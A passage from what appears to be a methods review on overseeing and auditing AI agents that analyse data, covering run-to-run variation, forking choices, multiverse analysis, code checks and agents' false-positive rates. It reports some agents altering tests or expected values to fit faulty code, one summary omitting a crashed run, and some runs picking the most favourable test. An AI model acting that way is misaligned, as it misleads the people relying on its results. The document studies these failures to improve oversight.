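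The outcome of a vote also depends on which agents take part. In the market experiment, the Claude agents would have voted 90 to 60 that volume grew. Adding the 35 Codex agents, nearly all of which counted shares, changes the result to 91 votes for growth and 94 for decline.

For numerical estimates, the overseer can report the *median*, which a few absurd values hardly affect. With an odd number of runs, the median is one run's estimate, so an auditor can open that run's code and see how it was calculated. The median works well when the estimates form a single cluster and differ through many small choices, but badly when they form two clusters. In the complaints example, the median is +2.9 points, but if two of the eleven runs that dropped the blanks had instead counted them as late, it would have been −2.5. The average of +0.5 is no better, because neither treatment of the blanks gives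 that answer.

Cui and Alexander recommend showing the variability when the purpose is to draw a conclusion from data, and suggest that combining runs might be acceptable when the purpose is prediction. The distinction makes sense because a forecaster can compare a combined forecast with what later happens and drop the method if it performs badly, whereas the agency can't check its analysis of complaints this way.

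Reporting the *whole distribution* makes more work for the reader, but it keeps the disagreement visible. For the agency, the overseer could write that eleven of 20 runs dropped the blank records and found a rise of 2.9 points, while nine counted them as late and found a fall of 2.5 points, with the confidence interval for each. The split of eleven to nine describes only how the two models tend to handle blank records, so it does not mean there is a 55% chance that the rate rose.

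### Letting the agents see each other's work

An alternative to combining the answers is to ask the agents to review one another and hope that they settle on the best analysis. The second and third stages of the market experiment tested this. In the second stage, each agent received two anonymous reviews of its report, one from a Sonnet agent and one from an Opus agent. The reviewers scored each part from 0 to 10 and described its main weaknesses, and the agent then revised its report. In the third stage, each agent read the five highest-scoring reports and revised its own again.

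The table gives the interquartile range of the agents' estimates after each stage, in percentage points a year.

| Property | Independent work | After reviews | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

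The reviews hardly changed the spread, although the agents did respond to them. Gao and Xiao found that 42% of agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point a year. But different agents received different criticisms and moved their estimates in different directions. Across all six properties, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

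The top-rated reports had a much stronger effect. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to it. The spread for price impact fell by 80%. Among agents that measured volume the same way, it fell by 97% or more.

The changes in the volume measure suggest that the agents were imitating the reports rather than judging them. Two of the five reports used dollars, two used shares, and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that started with shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure, yet the overall interquartile range stayed at 10.69. By the end, 88 agents were using shares, so the median estimate had presumably changed from a rise to a fall, even though the agents had no new data and no argument for preferring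 shares.

Imitation could also create new disagreements. Of the 87 agents that had measured efficiency with autocorrelation, 62 switched to variance ratios after reading reports that used them. Some kept the sign of the deviation and found an increase of about 5.5% a year, while others took its absolute value and found almost no trend. For volatility, nearly all the agents copied an adjustment for the unusual years 2020 and 2022. The estimated trend was then about 0.2% or 1.2% a year, depending on whether the agent used logarithms.

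The instructions may have encouraged the copying, because they told the agents that these reports had received the highest ratings and asked them to revise their work again. There was also no comparison group that revised its work a third time without seeing the reports. Human teams also converge when they see each other's work. In the European study, their spread fell by 47% over four stages, although most of the questions were different and the change was more gradual.

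Agreement that appears after agents have read the same reports is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right. Agents can still review each other's work, since a review may catch a mistake. But the overseer should measure the spread across the first reports, before any agent has seen another's, and keep those reports in the execution record.

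## Finding the choices that make the answers differ

The twenty runs on the complaints data gave different answers because they treated the blanks differently, which was easy to see. Real scripts differ in dozens of ways, most of which don't affect the answer, and the auditor has to find the few that do.

The auditor should look for these choices in the code. An agent might report only that it calculated the share of complaints resolved within thirty days. If the script stored each complaint's outcome as 1, 0 or blank and then called an averaging function, the function may have skipped the blanks by default. The run would then have dropped 800 records, with no mention in the report and no line of code that visibly deletes them. The auditor therefore has to work out what each command does to the data, including what it does by default.

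For a small batch, the auditor can make a table with a row for each run and a column for each decision, and enter the option each run used. Two operations count as the same option if swapping them would not change the analysis, so deleting the blank rows and skipping them in the average are one option, even if the code differs. Two options belong in the same column if a run can use only one of them. Dropping the blanks and counting them as late share a column because a run can't do both. Adjusting for the type of complaint gets its own column because a run can do that and also drop the blanks. Every column with more than one defensible entry is a fork.

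### How much of the spread a fork explains

The usual measure is the share of variance explained, written R². The auditor groups the runs by the option they took and calculates

R² = 1 − (variance within the groups) / (total variance).

R² is 100% if all runs that took the same option got the same estimate, and zero if the average estimate is the same for every option.

In the market experiment's volume question, the choice between dollars and shares explains 95% of the variance, and grouping the agents by that choice cuts the interquartile range from 10.7 points to at most 0.25. With 60% of agents near +6.1 and 40% near −4.6, the gap between the groups contributes a variance of about 0.6 × 0.4 × 10.7² ≈ 27.5. If that is 95% of the total, the variance left within the groups is about 1.4, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. An interquartile range of 0.25 would normally go with a standard deviation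 of only 0.2, so the remaining 5% probably comes from a few stray estimates. An auditor would look for errors in the scripts that produced them.

R² can be misleading when there are extreme estimates. For volatility, the choice between logarithms and plain values explains only 21% of the variance, but *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that grouping the agents by that choice reduces the interquartile range from 0.54 points to at most 0.12. The choice accounts for nearly all the ordinary disagreement but little of the extreme disagreement, so both figures are worth calculating.

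Some disagreements have no single source. For market efficiency, the choice that explains the most variance accounts for 17% of it, and the interquartile range among agents that took one of its options is 2.73 points, wider than the 2.43 points for all agents. The effect of one choice can also depend on another. Taking absolute values reverses the sign of the median among agents that measured autocorrelation, so the auditor has to compare combinations of choices.

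In small batches, forks can also appear to matter by chance. Suppose an auditor has twenty runs and checks thirty independent forks with two options each, none of which affects the answer. The chance that at least one fork will appear to explain a fifth of the variance is nearly 80%. The auditor can check for this by shuffling the option labels among the runs a thousand times and recording the largest R² each time. A fork that really affects the answer should have a higher R² than nearly all of those recorded values.

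Choices are also correlated. The Opus agents tended to use variance ratios and to take logarithms, so a simple comparison would attribute some of each choice's effect to the other. The auditor can separate the effects by changing one choice in a saved script and rerunning it. If changing only the treatment of the blanks moves the agency's rate from 26.9% to 21.5%, the auditor needs no statistics to show that this choice matters.

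### Extracting decisions from hundreds of scripts

A person can feasibly read twenty scripts but not two hundred. *ForkSCOPE*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at Columbia University, describes a system that uses language models to read the scripts and leaves disputed cases to a person.

The system first assigns every line of each script either to one decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing charts. It rejects any division that leaves a line out. It then divides the written report into claims and links each decision in the code to the claims that describe it. A decision with no linked claim is a silent decision. The system separately flags steps where the report's description differs from the code.

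The model then merges decisions that do the same thing. When a match is unclear, it keeps the decisions apart, because a wrong merge would make runs appear to agree when they don't. It puts two options in separate forks if one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Otherwise, it puts them in the same fork as rivals. Repeating an analysis with another option as a declared robustness check doesn't count as doing both. A program that doesn't use a model also separates any options labelled as rivals that appear together in two or more runs.

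The researchers tested the system on the football question. They combined 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* with 19 analyses from the original study by human teams that had shared their scripts. The system found 777 options in 317 forks, most of which only a few analyses had reached.

To find the contested forks, they calculated the effective number of options,

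1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of analyses that took an option, including the "option" of never facing the choice. A fork that splits the analyses 90 to 10 has 1.2 effective options, and one that splits them 60 to 40 has 1.9. Seventeen forks had more than 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses.

Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent, but that figure depends on which model does the reading. In one comparison, replacing Opus with Sonnet roughly doubled it, and nobody has established which model was more accurate.

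Despite the silent rate of only 7% to 9%, the system recovered just 64% or so of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the reports' prose alone. Presumably many sentences are specific enough to match to a decision in the code but too vague to reveal that decision on their own. An auditor who reads only the reports could miss about a third of the agents' decisions.

A checklist written in advance misses decisions too. The study that produced the agent analyses used its own 21 categories of decisions, and a third of the 1,120 items fitted none of them. The new system also picked up choices few people would think to list, such as switching off all warnings.

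The researchers could predict some of the results from the forks, but not most of them. The table shows how much of the variation the forks explained in analyses not used to fit the prediction.

| Result | 36 forks | The 17 contested forks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 29% | 26% |
| z-statistic | 31% | 25% |
| Size of the estimate (log odds ratio) | 8% | 3% |
| Width of the confidence interval | 4% | 5% |

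On the analyses used to fit the prediction, the 36 forks explained 49% of the variation in verdicts. The drop to 29% shows that a list of forks can easily appear to explain more than it does. The fork that contributed most to the verdict was the method of calculating standard errors, which affects whether an estimate is significant but not its size. This may be why the forks predicted verdicts better than estimates. The agents' prompts also ranged from neutral to an instruction to maximise support for the hypothesis, so some of the variation in verdicts may have come from how the agents interpreted their results.

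The map of forks itself varies between runs. When the researchers repeated the fork-building step on identical input, they got between about 281 and 317 forks. But the common forks were stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one complete build appeared again in a second. Processing the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each.

### Sampling choices or listing them

The methods so far depend on the choices the agents happened to make. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* formalises such sampling as Agentic Bootstrap, in which many agents analyse the data and log their choices. The alternative, multiverse analysis, is to list the defensible options in advance and run every combination.

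Sampling shows how often agents take each option and can uncover choices that nobody would have listed. It is also inefficient, because most new runs repeat combinations that earlier runs tried. With ten two-option forks, twenty runs that report one estimate each cover at most 2% of the specifications. Some combinations may never appear, because agents tend to make certain choices together.

A list covers the combinations evenly, and a computer can run them all in one go. But it gives every combination the same weight, including ones that no sensible analyst would choose, so its quality depends on the judgment of whoever writes it. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large number of alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm reviewers and hide meaningful effects.

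*When AI Analysts Disagree* uses listing for what it calls agentic multiverse analysis. Its starting point is a published study with data and code, but an overseer could apply the same steps to an agent's conclusion:

1. An agent records the study's main claim, a person checks that record, and another agent reproduces the original estimate. If it can't, the process stops.
2. An agent lists every choice and every plausible option, including options it suspects are wrong. It does not judge them.
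3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has to estimate the quantity the claim is about, suit the design of the study statistically, and not duplicate another option. This agent also picks the significance test, before anyone has seen an alternative estimate.
4. Another agent writes one script that runs the chosen combinations, usually 100 to 250 of them. From here on, the same data always give the same estimates.
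5. A reviewing agent compares the script with the list and sends it back if it finds a serious error.

The *survival rate* is the share of specifications in which the estimate has the published sign and a p-value below 0.05. The rate among specifications that share a single option can be even more useful. In one study, the conclusion survived in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. A reader who accepts the conclusion is therefore relying on the published definition.

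### What ten published studies showed

The researchers applied the method to ten studies from a management journal, which they kept anonymous. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 of them valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The table gives five of the results.

| Study | Specifications | Published sign | Survival rate | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | The direction is secure, but the effect is about half the published size |
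| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The original standard errors were probably too small |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | The published effect came from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment |
| F, main result | 96 | 100% | 67% | The conclusion holds in every specification with the authors' preferred form of the treatment variable |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 90 of the 91 surviving specifications also show an "effect" before the treatment began |

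Study C shows that a conclusion can lose statistical support even when the estimate barely changes. Its policy applied to whole areas, and units in the same area tend to change together, so its thousands of units provide less information than the same number of independent units would. The original analysis allowed for this correlation only within groups smaller than the areas. When the agents allowed for it within whole areas, the p-value of the original specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median estimate was slightly larger than the published one.

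Study J shows that a fairly high survival rate can be falsely reassuring. An "effect" appeared before the treatment happened, so the treatment can't have caused it, and whatever did may also have produced the later effect.

The survival rate depends on which specifications someone chose to list, so it is not the probability that a conclusion is true. The agency's rate is 26.9% whether the analysis drops the blanks or fills them with the average of the known records, and 21.5% if it counts them as late. The claim that the rate rose survives in two of these three specifications. If the auditor treats the first two as duplicates, it survives in one of two, even though the complaints data haven't changed.

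The assessments cost between $28 and $96 per study, with a median of $56, and took two to five hours of agent time. At that price, an overseer could afford to run and repeat one for any conclusion that matters.

Repeating the process is important. The researchers reran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the Claude models. The two versions gave the same rating to 66% of their shared options and reached the same overall judgment on six of the ten studies. The survival rates changed more. For one study, the rate went from 0% to 38% because GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different significance test. For another, it went from 10% to 46% because GPT-5.6 Sol's list never included a correction for trends that began before the treatment. In every such case they observed, leaving out a fork made the conclusion look more robust than it was. They recommend combining lists from several models.

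The ten studies were not a random sample of the journal's archive, so their survival rates don't show how robust its articles are in general. The method also can't test anything outside the data it receives, such as whether a survey question measured what it was supposed to.

### The same method on 324 finance papers

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a version of this method to 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an outside event, such as a new law, that affects some firms and not others. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications. They left out any option that would have changed what the estimate measured, so the estimates did not disagree simply because they measured different things.

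On average, 25% of a claim's specifications had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both conditions. Regardless of p-value, 68% of specifications had the published sign.

These figures probably overstate how fragile the papers are. The agents found the authors' own data for only eight of them and rebuilt nearly all the rest from databases, many of which have since changed. They reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the claims. Among those claims, an average of 41% of specifications supported the published result, compared with 14% for the others. Gao and Xiao point out that options that add noise can also make a true effect lose significance.

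In 16% of the claims, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. In one paper on a state law, the claim held in 100% of specifications with one modern estimation method, 81% with a second, and 2% with a third. The agents had accepted all three methods. Across the papers, the most influential choice typically changed the share of supporting specifications by 23 percentage points. With the option labels shuffled, the typical change was 7 points, so most of this influence was not chance.

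The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other. An auditor with little time could start there.

Authors often check robustness by changing one choice at a time, which can miss a lot. Among the claims the agents reproduced, the original specification supported the claim 81% of the time under the agents' significance test. Changing a single choice lowered this figure to 64%. It was 57% for specifications that differed from the original in two choices and 47% for those that differed in at least three.

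The agents also searched each paper for discussion of the choices that most threatened its claim. They found nothing on 42% of these choices, and a reason or a check for only 7%. The 42% covers only these choices, while the silent rate of 7% to 9% in the football analyses covers every decision. A report can mention nearly all of its decisions and still omit the one that determines the answer.

Gao and Xiao ran the process once per paper, with a single agent rating the options, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the results would differ if other agents repeated it. They report a reliability of 0.93, but they calculated it by comparing two halves of each paper's specifications. Both halves came from the same list and the same ratings, so we can't tell from this figure what a second list would have contained. The ten-study experiment suggests that the differences could be large.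 The process for measuring run-to-run variation also varies between runs, and nobody has yet measured that variation by repeating the process with the same model.

### Is it a different question, an error or a defensible choice?

Once the auditor knows which forks matter, the overseer has to decide what each one means, and it is safest to do so before seeing which option favours which answer. The *ForkSCOPE* viewer, for example, shows how much a fork contributes to the variation in results but hides which way each option moves them.

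Some forks exist because the question was unclear. The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that this was the main problem with the football study. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) restates their criticism that some teams apparently tested for a simple association between skin tone and red cards, while others tried to isolate racial bias by referees. On this view, much of the alarm about many-analyst studies is misplaced, because the analysts never had the same task. Auspurg and Brüderl still see value in such studies, and they recommend better ways to design them in a later paper, described in Quantitative Social Research's *New Publication*.

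Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered a similar criticism of the immigration study. They agreed that researchers should specify their hypotheses and estimands more carefully. But the teams' results varied widely even after adjustment for every recorded feature of the models, including the teams' choice of measures. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to know how much of the variation a clearer question would remove.

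*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) later tested this directly. In the experiment, 146 teams estimated how a US immigration policy affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

| Task | Interquartile range of estimates (percentage points) | Interquartile range of sample sizes |
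|---|---|---|
| Teams chose their own design | 3.1 | 295,187 |
| Organisers specified who to compare with whom | 4.0 | 29,144 |
| Organisers also supplied cleaned data | 2.4 | about 0 |

Specifying the design brought the sample sizes much closer together, but the estimates spread out slightly, largely because some teams didn't follow the instructions. Supplying cleaned data brought the estimates closer together, although the drop in variance was not statistically significant. Even with the same question, design and data, the teams' remaining choices produced estimates that spanned 2.4 points.

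The evidence from agents is also mixed. Grouping the volume estimates by definition removed almost all the disagreement, as the critics would expect. But the agents' estimates of the realized spread still differed when they shared one concept. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* received an estimand in advance and still reached different conclusions. An unclear question explains almost all of some disagreements and very little of others, so an overseer has to check for it at each fork.

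*Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a study in which several epidemiologists analysed the same data, offers a way to find the choices that make answers differ. It reports that the analyses seemed to have different estimands, and it lists five things that define an estimand: the population, the treatment, the outcome, the handling of events that happen along the way, and the summary measure. If two runs differ on any of these, they estimate different quantities. One of the paper's examples is the effect of getting married, which is not the same as the effect of many years of marriage.

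When the runs at a fork answer different questions, the overseer should choose the question that the decision requires. Somebody who wants to know how much money changes hands in a market needs the dollar figure, while a broker who earns a fee per share needs the share figure. The overseer can then rewrite the prompt, repeat the runs, and measure the spread again. Averaging +6.1% and −4.6% would answer neither question. If both questions matter, the report can give both figures and label them.

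Other forks can be removed because one option is wrong. For example, treating the survey code 999,996 as a person's income is an error, whatever the other runs did. The overseer should be able to point to the documentation, definition or calculation that the option violates. An unwelcome result doesn't show that an option is wrong, and neither does being in the minority, since most runs may share the mistake. After correcting the code, the auditor should re-execute every run that contained the error and keep the old result in the execution record.

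Even capable models can disagree about whether a choice is an error or defensible. The two versions of the multiverse analysis agreed in their ratings of 74% of the shared options about estimation methods, but only 60% of those about what to measure and whom to include. In the study whose survival rate went from 0% to 38%, one model required a test based on the study's random assignment, and a third model later rated that test questionable. Such cases need a person who knows the subject to make the decision and write down the reason, so that others can challenge it.

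If no option is wrong and all of them answer the same question, the disagreement is part of the result. The overseer should report the estimate under each option and identify the choice that makes the estimates differ. Running more agents will only show which option agents pick most often.

Sometimes new information can show which answer is right. Here, that depends on whether the agency resolved more than 100 of the 800 blank complaints (12.5%) on time. Staff could pick 100 of those complaints at random and look up their closing dates in letters or case notes. If the agency had resolved 40 of the 100 on time, the 95% interval would be about 31% to 50%. That is far above 12.5%, so the overseer could conclude that the rate in the sample rose.

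## Checking the code and the standard of evidence

An agent can choose a defensible method and still reach a wrong answer, either because its code doesn't do what the agent planned or because the agent accepts weak evidence. Repeating the analysis may not reveal either problem, since every run can contain the same bug or apply the same low standard. The auditor therefore has to check the code and then measure how often the agent answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".

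### Good plans with wrong code

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes an experiment at University College London in which an agent analysed data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The study's code had been released, so the researchers could compare the agent's work with reference results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes (Chat, Code and Cowork) on three versions of the task, running each combination three times, for 27 runs in total. They graded five stages of the work: proposing research questions, planning the analysis, running it, reporting the numbers and writing up the conclusions.

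In nine runs, the agent wrote its own plan, and all nine plans named the right statistical methods. But the runs with the two best plans produced the worst code. One plan said to treat eyesight, scored by the letters a patient can read on a chart, as a continuous measurement, but the script turned it into categories and crashed. The other plan said to leave the number of injections out of the model, but the script included it. In the published analysis, eyes that started five letters better reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate, while this script's estimate was 1.329. Nine plans are too few to show how planning and coding are related, but a good plan is not evidence that the code follows it.

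Some errors were identical in every run. All six Chat and Code runs that planned their own analysis included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because their scripts used a strict inequality at a cut-off. Comparing the counts from those six runs would not have revealed the error. When the researchers supplied a plan with explicit eligibility rules, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number of eyes. However, every run that used the data structure described in that plan put the injection count in the model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why.

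Other errors made the results look different or better than they were. Five runs reported a ratio of 1.075 because they measured the effect of one letter of starting vision instead of five. This is equivalent to a five-letter ratio of about 1.44 (1.075⁵), but a reader who missed the change of units would think that starting vision hardly mattered. Another run divided the patients' histories into too many intervals, giving 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised a measure of predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867.

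The numbers in the agent's text nearly always matched its logs, but one summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning that the original script had crashed. Of the 17 written summaries, eight were satisfactory, seven had minor problems, and two had serious ones. In one of the two, the agent concluded that a drug worked better on an outcome for which the published study had found no difference. In the other, it wrote that eyes with better starting vision lost good vision sooner. The code had reversed that result, but the agent reported it anyway, calling it paradoxical.

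The experiment used one dataset and a model that newer ones have replaced. The published analysis was an imperfect reference for checking the agent's results, because it violated one of its own statistical assumptions and did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent almost never looked for such problems unprompted, but it ran the diagnostic tests in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers asked for them.

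### What each check can catch

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line review | The script counts complaints closed in under thirty days, not within thirty | A mistake that the reviewer would also make |
| Assertions (conditions that stop the script if they are false) | A command silently removes 800 records | A wrong definition that leaves the row count unchanged |
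| Independent reimplementation | The script uses the wrong date column | A misunderstanding that both programs share |
| Shuffled data | The standard errors are too small | A bias that disappears when the data are shuffled |
| Planted effect | The script gets the size or direction of a change wrong | A problem in the real data that the planted data lack |

Reviewers should compare the code with the plan one decision at a time, paying particular attention to the plan's exclusions. Boundaries are easy to test with a few invented records. If the agency counts complaints resolved within 30 days, a reviewer can run the script on complaints closed after 29, 30 and 31 days and check that it counts only the first two.

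An agent can do much of this reading. In the multiverse method of *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the reviewing agent looks for code that doesn't match its label, weights that the script calculates but never uses, dates that the software misreads, and time windows that are off by one. It also recalculates three randomly chosen estimates. Three are enough to catch an error that affects every estimate, but if a tenth of the estimates are wrong, a random sample of three will include a wrong one only 27% of the time.

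Across the ten published studies, the reviewers recorded five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. Most were ordinary programming faults, but two concerned the statistical tests. One agent had labelled an invalid permutation procedure as a randomization test. A randomization test reassigns the treatment in ways that the original assignment could have produced, and compares the real estimate with the estimates from those reassignments. Shuffling the data in some other way also produces a p-value between 0 and 1, so the output looks normal. In the other case, the real effect had contaminated an agent's placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist.

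Correcting an error can also strengthen a finding. One of the ten studies compared the effect at the date of a policy change with "effects" at other dates. The reviewer found that many of the time windows around those other dates included the date of the actual change. After the agents moved the windows, the p-values from two joint tests of all the specifications fell from 0.09 and 0.12 to 0.035 and 0.006.

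In both statistical cases, the reviewing agent found the error before the researchers reviewed the same files. These counts show that a separate reviewer is useful, but not how many errors it misses. To measure that, someone would have to insert known bugs and count how many the reviewer finds.

### Making the script stop when something is wrong

For the complaints analysis, the auditor could add assertions that each year has 4,000 records at the start and after every step, that no complaint number is duplicated, that no closing date is earlier than its filing date, and that all durations are in days. The script that dropped the blanks would stop when the 2025 table shrank to 3,200 rows. The agent would then have to restore the records or state why it removed them.

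*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents make errors that don't stop a script. In 405 of 580 runs where an existing data-analysis agent had scored zero on a benchmark task, the agent had returned a normal-looking answer with no sign of failure. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired each row in one table with every row in the other and returned 25 rows instead of five. In another task, a join silently dropped a year of data.

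Their own system checks each operation before and after it runs. It rejects a join of two multi-row tables unless the agent says how to match the rows or asks for every combination. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". It lists every value in the column first, because a preview might omit values that appear further down.

Over 1,054 tasks, the system made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for the older agent. With the checks switched off, it made 377, so the checks prevented many errors but missed most of them. The most common remaining problem was using the wrong data or the wrong subset of it, which affected 15.6% of the answers delivered. Even when an assertion confirms that a table has 4,000 rows, someone still has to decide whether they are the right rows.

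### Writing the analysis again

For an independent reimplementation, a second person or agent receives the question, definitions and raw data, but not the original code or results, and writes a new program. The auditor then compares the two programs' intermediate counts and final estimates. A disagreement means that one program has an error or the definitions were ambiguous. Programs that agree may still share a mistake, as the six runs with 5,794 eyes did, so the second program should come from a different model or a person.

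Independence matters because agents are often poor judges of their own code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 engineering tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends under a load. The agents could run and test their programs before submitting them. The researchers then studied 249 wrong submissions:

| Problem with the agent's own checks | Share of the wrong submissions |
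|---|---|
| Tested too few conditions | 73.1% |
| Relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| Used a test that contained the same mistake as the program | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or its interpretation, to fit the wrong output | 12.0% |
| Changed the program after the last test | 6.0% |
| Used a test too lenient to catch the error | 4.4% |

A submission can have several of these problems. Language models assigned the categories, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 submissions, so the percentages are approximate. One agent's test allowed a margin of error larger than the movement being calculated, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Another agent changed a correct expected value to match its faulty program's output.

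Hamdi and colleagues then split programming and testing between two models. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the tests without seeing the source code and decided when to submit. The pair had an 88.8% chance of succeeding on all three attempts at a task, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. This comparison overstates the value of a separate tester, because Astra and Fable could not run code when they worked alone. The best result among the other models, which could run code, was 78.8%.

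The model that writes correct programs most often may not write the best tests. In a separate comparison without code execution, Fable wrote a correct program 87.1% of the time, the highest rate of 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones. Astra wrote a correct program 82.4% of the time, and 82.6% of its tests met that standard. The tasks had reference answers that a tester could approach from theory. A data analysis seldom has a reference answer, but an auditor can create data for which the answer is known.

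### Shuffling the data and planting an effect

One way to check the script is to run it on data whose real patterns have been removed by shuffling. The auditor of the complaints analysis randomly reassigns the year labels among the 8,000 records and runs the saved script again. Over 1,000 shuffles, the estimated changes should centre on zero, and about 50 should be statistically significant at the 5% level. If 200 are, the script's standard errors are too small.

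The shuffle should break only the relationship under test. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits the mistakes of language models, shuffles only whether each answer was wrong. The size of each group and the overlaps between groups stay the same, so any association the audit then finds is false. In the complaints data, cases handled by the same office may tend to have the same outcome. Shuffling individual records would break up that pattern, so it could hide standard errors that are too small.

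The auditor can test whether a script finds a real change by adding a change of known size to the data. Every record in the 2024 file has a closing date, so the auditor splits that file at random into two halves of 2,000 and labels one of them "2025". Suppose the agency resolved 480 complaints on time in each half, or 24%. The auditor then picks 100 late complaints in the half labeled "2025" and changes their closing dates so that they count as on time. This raises the rate in that half to 580 out of 2,000, or 29%, so a correct script should report a rise of exactly five percentage points.

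Both of the original scripts pass this test because no closing dates are blank yet. The auditor then removes 400 of the 2,000 invented 2025 closing dates, the same proportion as are blank in the real file. In one version, the auditor removes dates at random, from 116 on-time complaints and 284 late ones. In another, the auditor removes dates only from late complaints, as if the agency were still working on them.

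| Script | No blanks | Blanks at random | Blanks only on late complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the blanks | +5.0 | +5.0 | +12.3 |
| Counts the blanks as late | +5.0 | −0.8 | +5.0 |

Each script is right under one explanation of the blanks and wrong under the other. The test shows how large the error could be, but not which explanation is true of the real file. The shuffle test would not have exposed the problem, because it spreads the real blanks evenly over the two years, so both scripts find a change near zero.

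*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses the same idea, known as the plasmode approach, to compare methods for auditing language models. The approach keeps the structure of real data and plants known patterns in it, so researchers can count how many each method finds. They can also test the methods on data with no planted patterns, where every finding is a false positive.

Planting effects of several sizes also shows how small a change the analysis can detect. With 4,000 complaints a year and no blanks, a true rise of one percentage point from 24% would be statistically significant in about 18% of samples, a two-point rise in 54%, and a three-point rise in 87%. A report of "no significant change" would therefore be weak evidence against a one-point rise.

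### Testing the agent's judgment

Running a saved script on altered data tests the code, while giving that data to fresh runs of the agent also tests how it chooses methods and interprets the results. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* used fresh runs of GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. For each dataset, 100 runs analysed the real data and 100 analysed a version with each column shuffled separately. Every run also included a change that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a sentence predicting the result.

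On the shuffled data, the average score for each dataset was between 7 and 32 on a scale where 100 is a firm yes. The agent therefore usually concluded correctly that there was no effect, but in some runs it still answered yes. In one run, it tested whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, and gave a score of 80, as if high p-values were strong evidence. In other runs, it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one.

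The researchers counted a "yes" as well supported if the average score on the real data was reliably above 50 and the scores on real and shuffled data overlapped by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, used to test whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results, passed the first check with an average of 55.8 but failed the second with an overlap of 0.28. A mortgage dataset had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was 0.10.

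At least one run on each of the 11 datasets supported the claim being tested, so a report based on a single run could have supported any of the claims. Eight datasets settled into their final category within five to ten runs, while the mortgage data needed about 100. The threshold of 0.2 is a matter of judgment. Failing the checks does not prove there is no effect.

Agents are poor at estimating how stable a result is. A second agent read each analysis and predicted how often a repeat would give a higher score. Its predictions correlated with the actual rates at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

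### How often agents find a pattern that isn't there

Like a statistical test, an agent's verdict has a false-positive rate and a detection rate, and both are unknown until measured. Liu's experiment with simulated stock returns, published in November 2026, measured them for four agents. Each sample contained 700 months of returns and eight variables that might predict them. The agent could build a forecasting model and had to say whether the model would beat a forecast equal to the average of past returns. In 110 of the samples, none of the variables predicted returns. In 80 others, one variable explained 1% of the variation in returns, a weak but real signal.

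For comparison, Liu used a conventional regression test of nine candidates: the eight variables and recent average returns. Testing nine unrelated candidates at the 5% level produces at least one false positive 37% of the time. The conventional test corrects for this by requiring a p-value below about 0.006 for the best candidate.

| | Said yes with no signal (false positives) | Said yes with a weak signal (detections) |
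|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% |

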